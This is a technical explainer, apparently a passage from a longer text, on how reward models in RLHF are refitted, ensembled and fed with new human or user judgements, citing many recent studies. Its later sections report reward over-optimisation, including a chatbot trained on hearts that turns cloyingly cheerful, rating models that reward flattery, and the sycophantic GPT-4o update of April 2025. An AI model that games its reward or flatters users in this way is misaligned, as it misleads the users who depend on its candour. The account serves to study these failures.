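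No way of combining reward models' scores helps if all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using reward models trained on real human preferences for two tasks and on factuality labels for a third. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they disagreed more as the policy changed.

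The disagreement was larger between reward models with different pretraining, and ensembles of these models worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining. But pretraining several language models takes much more compute than fine-tuning one several times, and the reward models still shared errors. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote ones that were too short, those trained for summary quality became too wordy, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the KL penalty and ensembles complement each other.

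Some designs need fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges several specialised parts into one reward model, and also describes earlier ensembles whose members share most of their parameters. Sharing parameters saves resources, but it may also make the members more likely to make the same errors.

### Reweighting stored judgements

Another safeguard is to refit the reward model so that it is most accurate for the responses the policy writes now. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with the original judgements, without any new ones. They multiply each stored pair's loss by an importance weight:

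$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

As before, μ is the logging policy and π is the current policy. The probability of a person's verdict on a given pair is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the importance weight.

Suppose the company's reward model can learn only whether longer answers are better. In 80 stored pairs, customers preferred a 200-word answer to a 100-word one. In another 20, they preferred a 300-word answer to a 400-word one. Fitted to these pairs, the model gives the longer answer an 80% chance of winning. The policy then changes, making 100- and 200-word answers each half as probable as before and 300- and 400-word answers each twice as probable. Each of the 80 pairs now has a weight of ¼, for a total of 20, and each of the 20 pairs has a weight of 4, for a total of 80. After refitting with these weights, the model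 gives the longer answer a 20% chance of winning, which is right for most of what the policy now writes.

With enough data, a reward model flexible enough to learn both patterns would not need this correction. The correction matters when fitting one pattern better means fitting the other worse. In a two-dimensional toy problem that Ackermann and colleagues tested with a very small reward model, the method with full weights came close to the best possible policy in three rounds, while PPO with the original reward model stagnated.

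For language models, they refit the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. At the same time, they make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the refitted reward model should be accurate near that policy. They also reset PPO's critic. An eight-billion-parameter reward model replaced people, both to judge about 278,000 training pairs and to compare the final responses with reference answers:

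| Task and policy | PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | With one refit | With two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the judgements instead, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with two refits. Ackermann and colleagues report in their appendix that training took 653 minutes with two refits, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. As with other reward models, the saving is in human judgements only.

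It is less clear that reweighting produced these gains, because the refitted reward model trained on almost equally weighted pairs. Full weights would have varied enormously, so the researchers capped each ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. By their formula, a pair that has become a million times as probable gets a weight of 1.002, and one that has become a millionth as probable gets 0.986.

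A separate test on summaries also points to the moved KL reference as another cause of the improvement. PPO alone reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the complete method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two, so most of the improvement came from the new reference. These were single runs, and results in the main experiment varied by two to three points between runs. The researchers did not test a reward model refitted with exactly equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of reweighting.

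Moving the reference lets the policy drift further from its starting point, but weakening the penalty did not have the same benefit. Ackermann and colleagues tried penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.05 with the original reference, and none achieved as high a true reward as their method. They did not compare their method with an ensemble, though they note that the two could be combined.

Reweighting the stored judgements gives no information about kinds of responses that nobody judged. If the company's policy starts writing 800-word answers and the longest judged answer has 400 words, the company cannot learn whether customers like the longer answers by reweighting the stored pairs. The weights always exist in theory, because language models give every possible response some probability, but a finite dataset contains very few responses that the policy was unlikely to write when the judgements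 were collected. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and one of its terms shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements. If the largest weight rose from 1 to 10, keeping that term the same would require 100 times as many judgements.

### Repeated rounds of refitting

New judgements of the current policy's responses can fill such gaps. Gao and colleagues predicted that if their constants stayed the same and the policy covered its total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, true reward would be b·d·ln k higher than with a single reward model. At the distance where true reward peaks in a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the true reward of one.

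In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a simulated judge. In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The judge chose the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model.

In the first round, true reward fell sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the measured and true rewards were much closer, although some over-optimisation remained. Improvements became small after the third round.

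Training each reward model on all the judgements collected so far worked best. A mixed sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data, was only slightly better than the latest judgements alone. Judgements of earlier policies were therefore still worth using, and their benefit seems to come mainly from the larger amount of data.

Keeping the old reward models was less useful. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far and averaging their parameters, but neither was clearly better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, ensembles came close to the results from pooled judgements.

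The policy's starting point also mattered, and returning to the original policy in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a new reward model. Gao and colleagues' prediction was for a policy that continues from where it stopped and takes short steps, but the first round here continued well after true quality had peaked. A company that wants to keep training the same policy would therefore need to stop each round before true quality falls, and it cannot detect that point from the reward model's own scores.

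## Collecting new judgements during training

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses people judged. The most direct remedy is to have people judge the policy's current responses. A company that can afford 200,000 judgements therefore has to decide whether to collect them all before training starts, tens of thousands at a time, or a few dozen at a time while training runs.

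### Three schedules

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested all three schedules at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. In each schedule, a judge picks one of two responses to a prompt, and judgements arrive in batches of 64.

With a fixed dataset, the starting policy generates every response the judge sees. The company fits a reward model to the judgements and then trains the policy against it.

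With periodic rounds, the company repeats these steps:

1. Collect 400 batches, or 25,600 judgements, on responses from the latest policy.
2. Fit a new reward model to all the judgements so far, including those from earlier rounds.
3. Train a new policy against it, starting again from the original model.

With continuous updates, the reward model and then the policy are adjusted slightly after each batch of 64 judgements. The next 64 judgements are about the adjusted policy's responses, and neither model is ever retrained from scratch.

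| Schedule | Policies judged over 200,000 judgements | Use of a judgement from the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 1 | One pass, in one reward model |
| Periodic rounds | About 8 | One pass in each of about 8 reward models |
| Continuous updates | Up to 3,125 | One update of a single reward model |

The continuous schedule thus reuses old judgements the least. Asghari and colleagues say that shorter periods generally improve periodic training, but each round requires training two models from scratch, so very short periods take too much computation.

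Asghari and colleagues call the first schedule "offline" because the judgements are fixed, although the policy still generates new responses for the reward model to score. In ordinary DPO, which is also called offline, the responses are fixed as well.

### Weekly rounds with human judges

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's reward models were least reliable at high scores, probably because few of the judged responses were that good. So about once a week, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare responses from its best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies.

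Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which would make each new round of comparisons less varied. To counter this, Bai and colleagues deployed several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

They also tested whether the new comparisons were better training data than the old ones or helped only by increasing the total. One 52-billion-parameter policy used a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. Another used a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons, split equally among responses from the early models, responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The policies' training prompts also differed, because they came from the same conversations as the comparisons.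 Still, the experiment is valuable because people made the judgements used in both training and evaluation, and both reward models were fitted to the same number of comparisons.

Comparisons collected later were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the early models, 70% of the pre-selected pairs and 67% of pairs from the weekly policies. When both responses are good, the difference between them is smaller.

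Meta used a similar weekly schedule for Llama 2. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta started with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout. Other models had written the responses being compared, so Meta evidently considered even very off-policy judgements worth reusing.

An old reward model is less useful than the judgements it was trained on. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated rounds of improvement to a chat model in production, tested reward models on batches of judgements collected after their training. The models correctly predicted 55–60% of choices in one kind of chat data and 50–55% in another, where guessing would get 50%. Noisy judgements may explain part of this low accuracy. However, the labels were consistent across periods, so pooling old and new judgements did not give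 the reward model conflicting labels.

### Fresh responses compared with fixed ones

Most comparisons of online and offline training use new responses for the online policy but collect no new human judgements. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using IPO, a relative of DPO. Their offline policy trained on stored pairs of responses, while their online policy generated new pairs throughout training, which were labelled by a preference model fitted to the same stored pairs. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced the human judges, and the policies had 770 million parameters.

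Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets (summaries, general chat, helpfulness and harmlessness). It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Better tuning of the online runs does not explain the gap, because the offline results came from a range of settings and the online results from only one.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, made a similar comparison with DPO and Llama 3 8B, using an existing reward model as the judge. The measure was the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot test in which an AI judge compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length:

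| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Three passes over pairs from the starting policy | 41.3% |
| One round of fresh pairs | 39.8% |
| Two rounds | 43.2% |
| Three rounds | 45.4% |

The first round of online training, like offline training, uses pairs from the starting policy, so two more passes over such pairs seem to have added about 1.5 points, compared with 5.6 for two more rounds of fresh pairs. Without the length correction, the final results were closer, at 43.5% for online training and 41.2% for offline. On summaries, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, offline DPO began to get worse after its first pass, while online DPO kept improving.

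But three rounds also require three sets of new labels. A reward model supplies them at almost no cost, whereas a company relying on people would have to pay for every set. The experiment shows that the policy learns more from fresh pairs than from repeated ones, but it doesn't show which approach works better with a fixed number of human judgements.

### The coverage argument

Suppose one in ten of the assistant's answers is a numbered list of steps, and customers usually prefer such lists. If the starting policy writes 10,000 pairs of answers, only about 100 contain two lists. Judgements of these pairs are enough to show that lists are better than other answers, but they provide little information about which lists are best. After one update, the policy might write lists half the time, so another 10,000 pairs would include about 2,500 with two lists. This second batch would provide more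 information about which lists are best, and updating the policy on it would make the third batch more informative still.

Researchers call this property coverage, meaning how well the judged responses represent the differences that matter among good responses. Kim and colleagues proved how much improving coverage can help. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy may cover the best policy's responses, with 1 for perfect coverage. Let R limit how far the best policy's parameters can be from the starting ones, and let ε be the error allowed in those parameters. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the numbers of judgements needed are

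$$n_{\text{offline}}\approx\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{online}}\approx\max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\}$$

The offline figure is for the worst case. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, it is 100,000, compared with about 3,900 online. Poor coverage multiplies the whole offline requirement because every judgement is about the starting policy's responses. In online training, poor coverage matters mainly until the policy is close to the best one.

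The proof assumes that the policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the response, that the best policy is attainable, and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Each batch must also be large enough for the first update to go in a useful direction. Real language models satisfy these conditions only loosely, so a company cannot use the formulas to calculate its annotation budget, but they do suggest how to divide one between batches. If coverage improves fast enough, the best plan uses large batches at the start, when each judgement is least informative, and another large batch at the end for precision.

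The judge can only compare responses that the policy produces, even when those responses are fresh. If only one answer in a million is a numbered list, 10,000 pairs will probably contain none, so no judgement can favour one. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as the main limit of online preference training.

Coverage also does not fully explain the advantage of online training. Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. These pairs had exactly the coverage of the online run, including the late, high-quality responses, yet they improved offline training very little on every dataset except Chatbot Arena, the general chat dataset among the four tested. Mild shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with what Noukhovitch and colleagues found, that slightly stale responses work nearly as well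 as fresh ones. Pairs written entirely by a strong, fully trained policy hardly helped the starting policy. Offline training improved when the pairs came from a policy close to the one being trained.

A rival explanation concerns the KL penalty. As the example of the unjudged response C showed, DPO's loss does not account for probability that moves to responses outside the stored pairs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap between online and offline methods to this kind of faulty regularisation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes one remedy, a hybrid method called HyPO that learns preferences from stored pairs but measures the KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy. If this explanation is right, a company can get part of the benefit of online training by generating text, without collecting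 new judgements.

For some purposes, a fixed dataset may be enough. Kang (2026) proved in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that if a company only needs its reward model to pick the best response, the expected loss from picking the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of judgements, even if the starting policy wrote all the responses. The proof assumes that the best response beats every alternative by a clear margin and that the set of candidate reward models includes the true one. The margin is a strong assumption, because a long answer usually has near-equivalents that differ by a word or two.

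### Google DeepMind's continuous schedule

Asghari and colleagues combined continuous updates with a rule for choosing which responses to collect judgements on. Their policy and reward model both started from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had been trained on example answers but not yet with RLHF. They trained on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other topics, and kept back 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

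Each cycle works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The algorithm selects two responses per prompt, and the judge picks the better one.
3. The 64 choices produce one update of the reward model.
4. The updated reward model scores the 16 responses to each prompt. The policy makes one update from two pairs per prompt, the pair that the judge saw and the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
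5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, which the judge never sees. It makes a second update from the highest and lowest scores and from the second-highest and second-lowest.

The 64 judgements therefore guide the policy on up to 256 pairs. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so it raises the better response and lowers the worse one. For a response y paired with y′, the update is

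$$\Big(P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

together with a KL penalty. P is the reward model's probability that the judge would prefer y, and ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Suppose P is 0.9 for the better response and ε is 0.05. The better response gets a weight of +0.45 and the worse one −0.35, instead of +0.4 and −0.4.

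Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues found this by experiment and offer no theory for it. The nudge lowers the baseline from 0.5 to 0.5 − ε. A constant change to the baseline does not alter the average update when the responses are plain samples from the policy, but this algorithm picks the extremes of 16 responses and samples each token from only the five most probable ones. The nudge may therefore work for the same reason as the low baselines that theorists recommend for off-policy data, by giving successes more weight than failures.

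The KL penalty also differs from the usual one. It keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters rather than to the starting model, so the policy can move far from the starting model if it does so gradually. Ackermann and colleagues got much of their improvement from a similar change, updating the reference model each time they refitted the reward model.

### Asking where the reward models disagree

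The simpler version of the algorithm picks the two responses in step 2 at random from the 16, while the full version picks the pair for which the reward model's prediction of the outcome is most uncertain.

A predicted probability of 50% can have two causes. The responses may be equally good, in which case the judge's choice is random and uninformative. Or the model may not yet have learned which one people prefer, in which case the choice is very informative. A single reward model's prediction doesn't distinguish these cases, but the variance of predictions across a group of models can. If 100 models all predict 50%, the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and the judge's choice will be evidence against half of the models.

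Training 100 complete reward models would take far too much computation. Asghari and colleagues instead added 100 small output networks, called heads, to one shared model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each head adds the output of a network that learns to that of a random network that stays fixed. The fixed networks make the heads disagree at first. Training gradually removes this disagreement for the kinds of responses that the judge has compared, but not for others. For every prompt, the algorithm considers all 120 pairs of the 16 responses and sends the judge the pair with the highest variance across the heads.

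In one example, the model had to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral". Coste and colleagues used disagreement between reward models to avoid uncertain responses, whereas this method uses it to choose which responses to collect judgements on.

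With fewer than 20,000 judgements, the full algorithm matched the win rate that the fixed-dataset schedule reached with 200,000. Versions that updated the policy directly from the judge's choices, without a reward model, did somewhat better than the fixed-dataset schedule but were not competitive with the continuous schedule.

The method generates 2,048 responses per cycle for 64 human judgements, or 32 responses per judgement. At 20,000 judgements, that comes to about 640,000 responses. The fixed-dataset schedule uses about 800,000 responses for 200,000 judgements, half for the judge to compare and half for training the policy. The method therefore reached the same final quality with fewer human judgements and without generating more text.

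### Testing the tenfold and thousandfold claims

All of these responses were judged by a reward model, not by people. The judge was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues chose a judge much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be too complex for the nine-billion-parameter reward model to copy easily. Its choices were random, in proportion to its scores, which imitates some of the noise in human judgements.

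The simulated judge was still easier to learn from than people are, because its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, matching the reward model's assumption, and its preferences never changed. The same judge also determined the final win rates. If it had faults that people do not share, a method that learned its preferences ten times as fast would learn those faults equally fast, and doing so would raise its win rate.

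Real judgements also take time. The 20,000 judgements make up about 313 batches, and each batch has to come back before the next can begin. Working in parallel, 64 annotators who took at most five minutes per pair could finish in about 26 hours of work. With the weekly deliveries that Lambert describes, the same schedule would take six years. A company with such a contract can use periodic rounds but not continuous updates.

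The claim of a thousandfold gain is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

to the win rates w after n judgements, with separate values of a and b for each method. The fitted curves predict that the new algorithm with one million judgements would match the fixed dataset with one billion. The experiments had only 200,000 prompts, with one judgement each, so the second figure is 5,000 times beyond the data.

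Projections this long are very sensitive to b. Together, the two claims imply that increasing the new method's judgements fiftyfold, from 20,000 to one million, has the same effect as increasing the old method's 5,000-fold. For this to be true, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at one million judgements would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods would approach a win rate of 100% with enough judgements, but a nine-billion-parameter model may well stop improving before it gets close to 100%.

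The measured tenfold gain depends on the shape of the baseline's curve. When a method improves very slowly with more data, a modestly better method can match its quality with far fewer judgements. The fixed-dataset schedule also trained its policy on random pairs, without the nudge. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that training on the best and worst of several responses speeds up learning even when the judgements are the same. Some of the tenfold gain may therefore come from better policy updates, and a fixed-dataset run with the same updates would show how much.

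### Does it pay to choose the pairs?

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers focuses on the choice of pairs. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 responses to each test prompt. Every method they compared trained the reward model from a replay buffer of the latest 3,200 judgements, so the differences in results come from how the methods chose pairs and modelled the reward.

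Choosing the pair with the greatest disagreement worked very well at first, then fell far behind another method, double Thompson sampling. This method picks one of its reward models at random, takes the response that model scores highest, and repeats this until it has two different responses. With about a tenth as many judgements, it matched what random pairs achieved with 30,000. Choosing by disagreement probably fell behind because it can lead the algorithm to ask about two bad responses. The answer reduces the reward model's uncertainty but does not help the algorithm find the best response.

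Asghari and colleagues nevertheless used greatest disagreement in 2026. It may be less wasteful there because the policy keeps improving, so fewer of its 16 responses are bad. They did not report a comparison with double Thompson sampling. As in the later work, the judge was simulated.

Many exploration algorithms are optimistic, which means they favour responses whose reward might be high, and this can also waste judgements. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can happen with comparisons. Suppose answer A is good and answers B and C are equally bad, but nobody has yet compared B or C with A. An optimistic algorithm may favour B and C because they might be better than A. If it draws both responses from the updated policy, it keeps comparing B with C, which provides no information about A. With rewards between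 0 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, Li and Yan's theoretical result implies that one such algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the best policy for about 11,000 rounds.

One remedy is to take one response from the current policy and the other from the previous one, so that each judgement compares the policy before and after its latest change. This method provably learns efficiently when there is a single prompt and a limited set of possible responses. The bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it is too large to be meaningful for a language model. However, a company could easily adopt the sampling rule.

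*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that one selection rule did little or no better than random selection in online DPO with recent small models. The rule first chose prompts on which the policy's output was most uncertain, then kept pairs with a large difference in predicted reward. The paper attributes the result to the models' extensive knowledge from pretraining and to their fresh responses being varied enough without selection. The rule also differs from the one used at Google DeepMind, which relies on disagreement between the reward model's heads. A large predicted difference often means that the reward model can already predict which response would be preferred, whereas disagreement between heads is a sign that it can't. The study tested only this one rule, on models well below 70 billion parameters.

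Choosing prompts can also save computation. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates which prompts would change the policy most before the policy generates full sets of responses to them. This cut total computation to about a third on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with similar final performance. A reward model chose the preferred responses, so the saving was in generation and training, not in human judgements.

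### Reuse or better questions?

Repeated training on the same judgements explains little of the gain at Google DeepMind. Asghari and colleagues describe one reward-model update per batch and mention no replay buffer. The 100 heads all learn from the same choice, but in parallel during a single pass. The periodic schedule reuses judgements far more because it refits on every stored judgement.

The judgements get a second kind of use through the reward model, which applies what it learned from them to pairs that nobody judged. This was clearly important, because the versions without a reward model did much worse. The fixed-dataset schedule also had a reward model, but the new algorithm added judgements about the policy's current responses, a better choice of pairs, and stronger policy updates. Experiments by Bai and colleagues, which used real people, support the first of these additions, and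 experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues support the second.

Dwaracherla and colleagues used a replay buffer to reuse old judgements while collecting new ones. But their language model never changed, and every method they compared had the buffer, so the experiment does not show how much the reuse helped. Wolf and colleagues, who collected judgements in periodic rounds, found that fitting the reward model to all past judgements worked better than fitting it to only the latest. Google DeepMind's continuous schedule may therefore be getting less from its judgements than it could. A replay buffer for its reward model would be simple to add, though the main risk is overfitting.

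## When live users supply the feedback

Reusing a stored judgement assumes that the person would still give it today and that it measured the right thing. Simulated judges and automatic checks meet the first condition because their standards never change. People's standards can rise as a model improves, and people may also reward answers that please them but do them no good. The software that turns their reactions into rewards can also contain mistakes. Each further training pass over the logged data repeats all these errors.

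### Praise for an action or for an improvement

Researchers ran into the problem of changing standards when they had people train game characters and robots in real time. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. A model learns to predict this feedback for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. An earlier learning method had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines.

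TAMER treats feedback as a lasting label on the action, so the model can train on it repeatedly, like any other stored example. Knox and Stone conjectured, but did not test, that trainers expect more as the agent improves, which would make the feedback a "moving target" and early labels less reliable.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route without crossing certain green cells. The dog's moves were in fact fixed in advance. In the first two attempts it crossed the green cells, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third attempt every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback for its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

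| The dog's first two attempts | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen the dog do worse and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

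$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The advantage of taking action a in situation s is Q − V, where Q is the value of taking a and then following the current policy π, and V is the average value of what π would do in s. Suppose the company's assistant has three possible answers to a question, which 20%, 60% and 90% of customers would accept. When the assistant always gives the worst answer, the middle one has an advantage of +0.4. When it always gives the best answer, the middle one has an advantage of −0.3. The same change in policy reduces the best answer's advantage from 0.7 to zero, which fits the observation that trainers stop praising what an agent already does reliably.

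The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports this formula. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet people gave that dog −18.3. They may have been reacting to the dog not having changed after two rounds of feedback.

COACH puts the person's feedback directly into the policy-gradient update in place of the advantage, so it needs no model of the feedback. One of the researchers used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball. Each took less than two minutes to train. TAMER learned only three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test of TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after one more reward for doing so, it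 drove forward. If TAMER's model had predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for driving, a reward of 1 for staying would have lowered the prediction for staying, eventually below the one for driving. Under COACH, any positive reward makes the rewarded action more probable.

### Replaying feedback whose meaning has changed

If COACH's view is right, a stored score of +0.4 is relative to the old policy in use when the user gave it. This need not cause harm, because the old average V is the same for all responses to one prompt from one old policy. It therefore acts as a constant baseline, and exact importance weights remove its effect on the average update.

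Mixing feedback from different periods is riskier. Suppose the middle answer got +0.4 early, and the best answer got about zero later, after the policy had adopted it. A reward model that fits both labels will rank the middle answer first. Importance weights could correct this only if the early data also included the best answer, which the early policy may never have given. Comparing two responses shown together should largely avoid the problem, since the person applies the same standard to both.

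Two algorithms from this period replayed human feedback, one based on each view. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. Its buffer stored every feedback signal, about 1,000 in a 15-minute session, with the actions from roughly the preceding four seconds that the signal might refer to. The algorithm updated the network immediately after each new signal, and also updated it from the buffer every ten time steps. A new signal arrived about every 25 steps, so the algorithm made about two and a half replay updates per signal.

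Nine people used Deep TAMER to train agents for the Atari game Bowling. After seven minutes, the agents scored higher on average than their trainers, and six of the nine became better players than the person who had trained them. The original TAMER, which learns from each action once, failed to learn a useful policy in the same time. But it also used the linear model, so the comparison does not show how much replay contributed.

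*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) added a buffer to COACH. The resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, stores sequences of up to ten actions, each ending with a feedback signal, and replays them with an importance weight for each action. Two of the researchers trained agents in Minecraft to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals per task.

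These weights adjust for how probable an action has become, but the stored +1 or −1 stays the same, even though the method assumes that feedback depends on the policy. The weights are also inexact, because the agent always took its most probable action instead of sampling one, so that people could follow its behavior. Late in the patrol task, some replay updates made the agent cut across the middle of the room. It usually recovered after a few more updates, while Deep TAMER's lapses were irreversible in some trials. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the lapses to forgetting, which is common in neural networks. Outdated feedback could also have caused them, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

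Silence is also hard to interpret. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reports that some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others mostly punish, and that the instructions trainers receive can change what their silence means. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, because they may have stopped paying attention. How to treat silence matters far more for a chatbot, because its users rarely react.

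### Hearts and thumbs

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on reactions from users of Meta's AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a message, and about 0.1% of messages get one. They fitted a reward model to a million messages, labelling each message 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts.

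In a live test with at least a million prompts per group, a small weight on hearts increased their rate by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased it by 28%. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version trained without hearts, and the larger weight reduced helpfulness more. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When hearts were weighted too heavily, the model began ending its messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", an example of over-optimisation.

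The reward model had seemed very reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But Meta had not trained those versions directly to earn hearts, so the correlation shows that the model could rank ordinary chatbots and gives much less assurance about a policy that has learned to raise its score. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely like being refused.

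*CharacterFlywheel* describes similar trouble with models that predict a thumbs-up. Users often left clarifying questions unrated and rewarded the final answer, so the models learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the models learned to score flattery highly. The proportion of positive ratings varied between kinds of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings by recognising the task without judging the response. It could also rely on how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training the policy directly against these predictions and used them only as extra scores when choosing among candidate responses.

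These problems differ from the problem with eBay's star ratings, which contained almost no usable information about translation quality. Hearts and thumbs predict what users will like, and a policy can learn from them very effectively, but being liked is only part of being useful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

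OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 above a flattering one, and a new thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 above the candid one. With 25% of the weight on the thumbs signal, the candid answer leads by 0.025. With 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.01, and training starts to favour flattery, although neither signal has changed.

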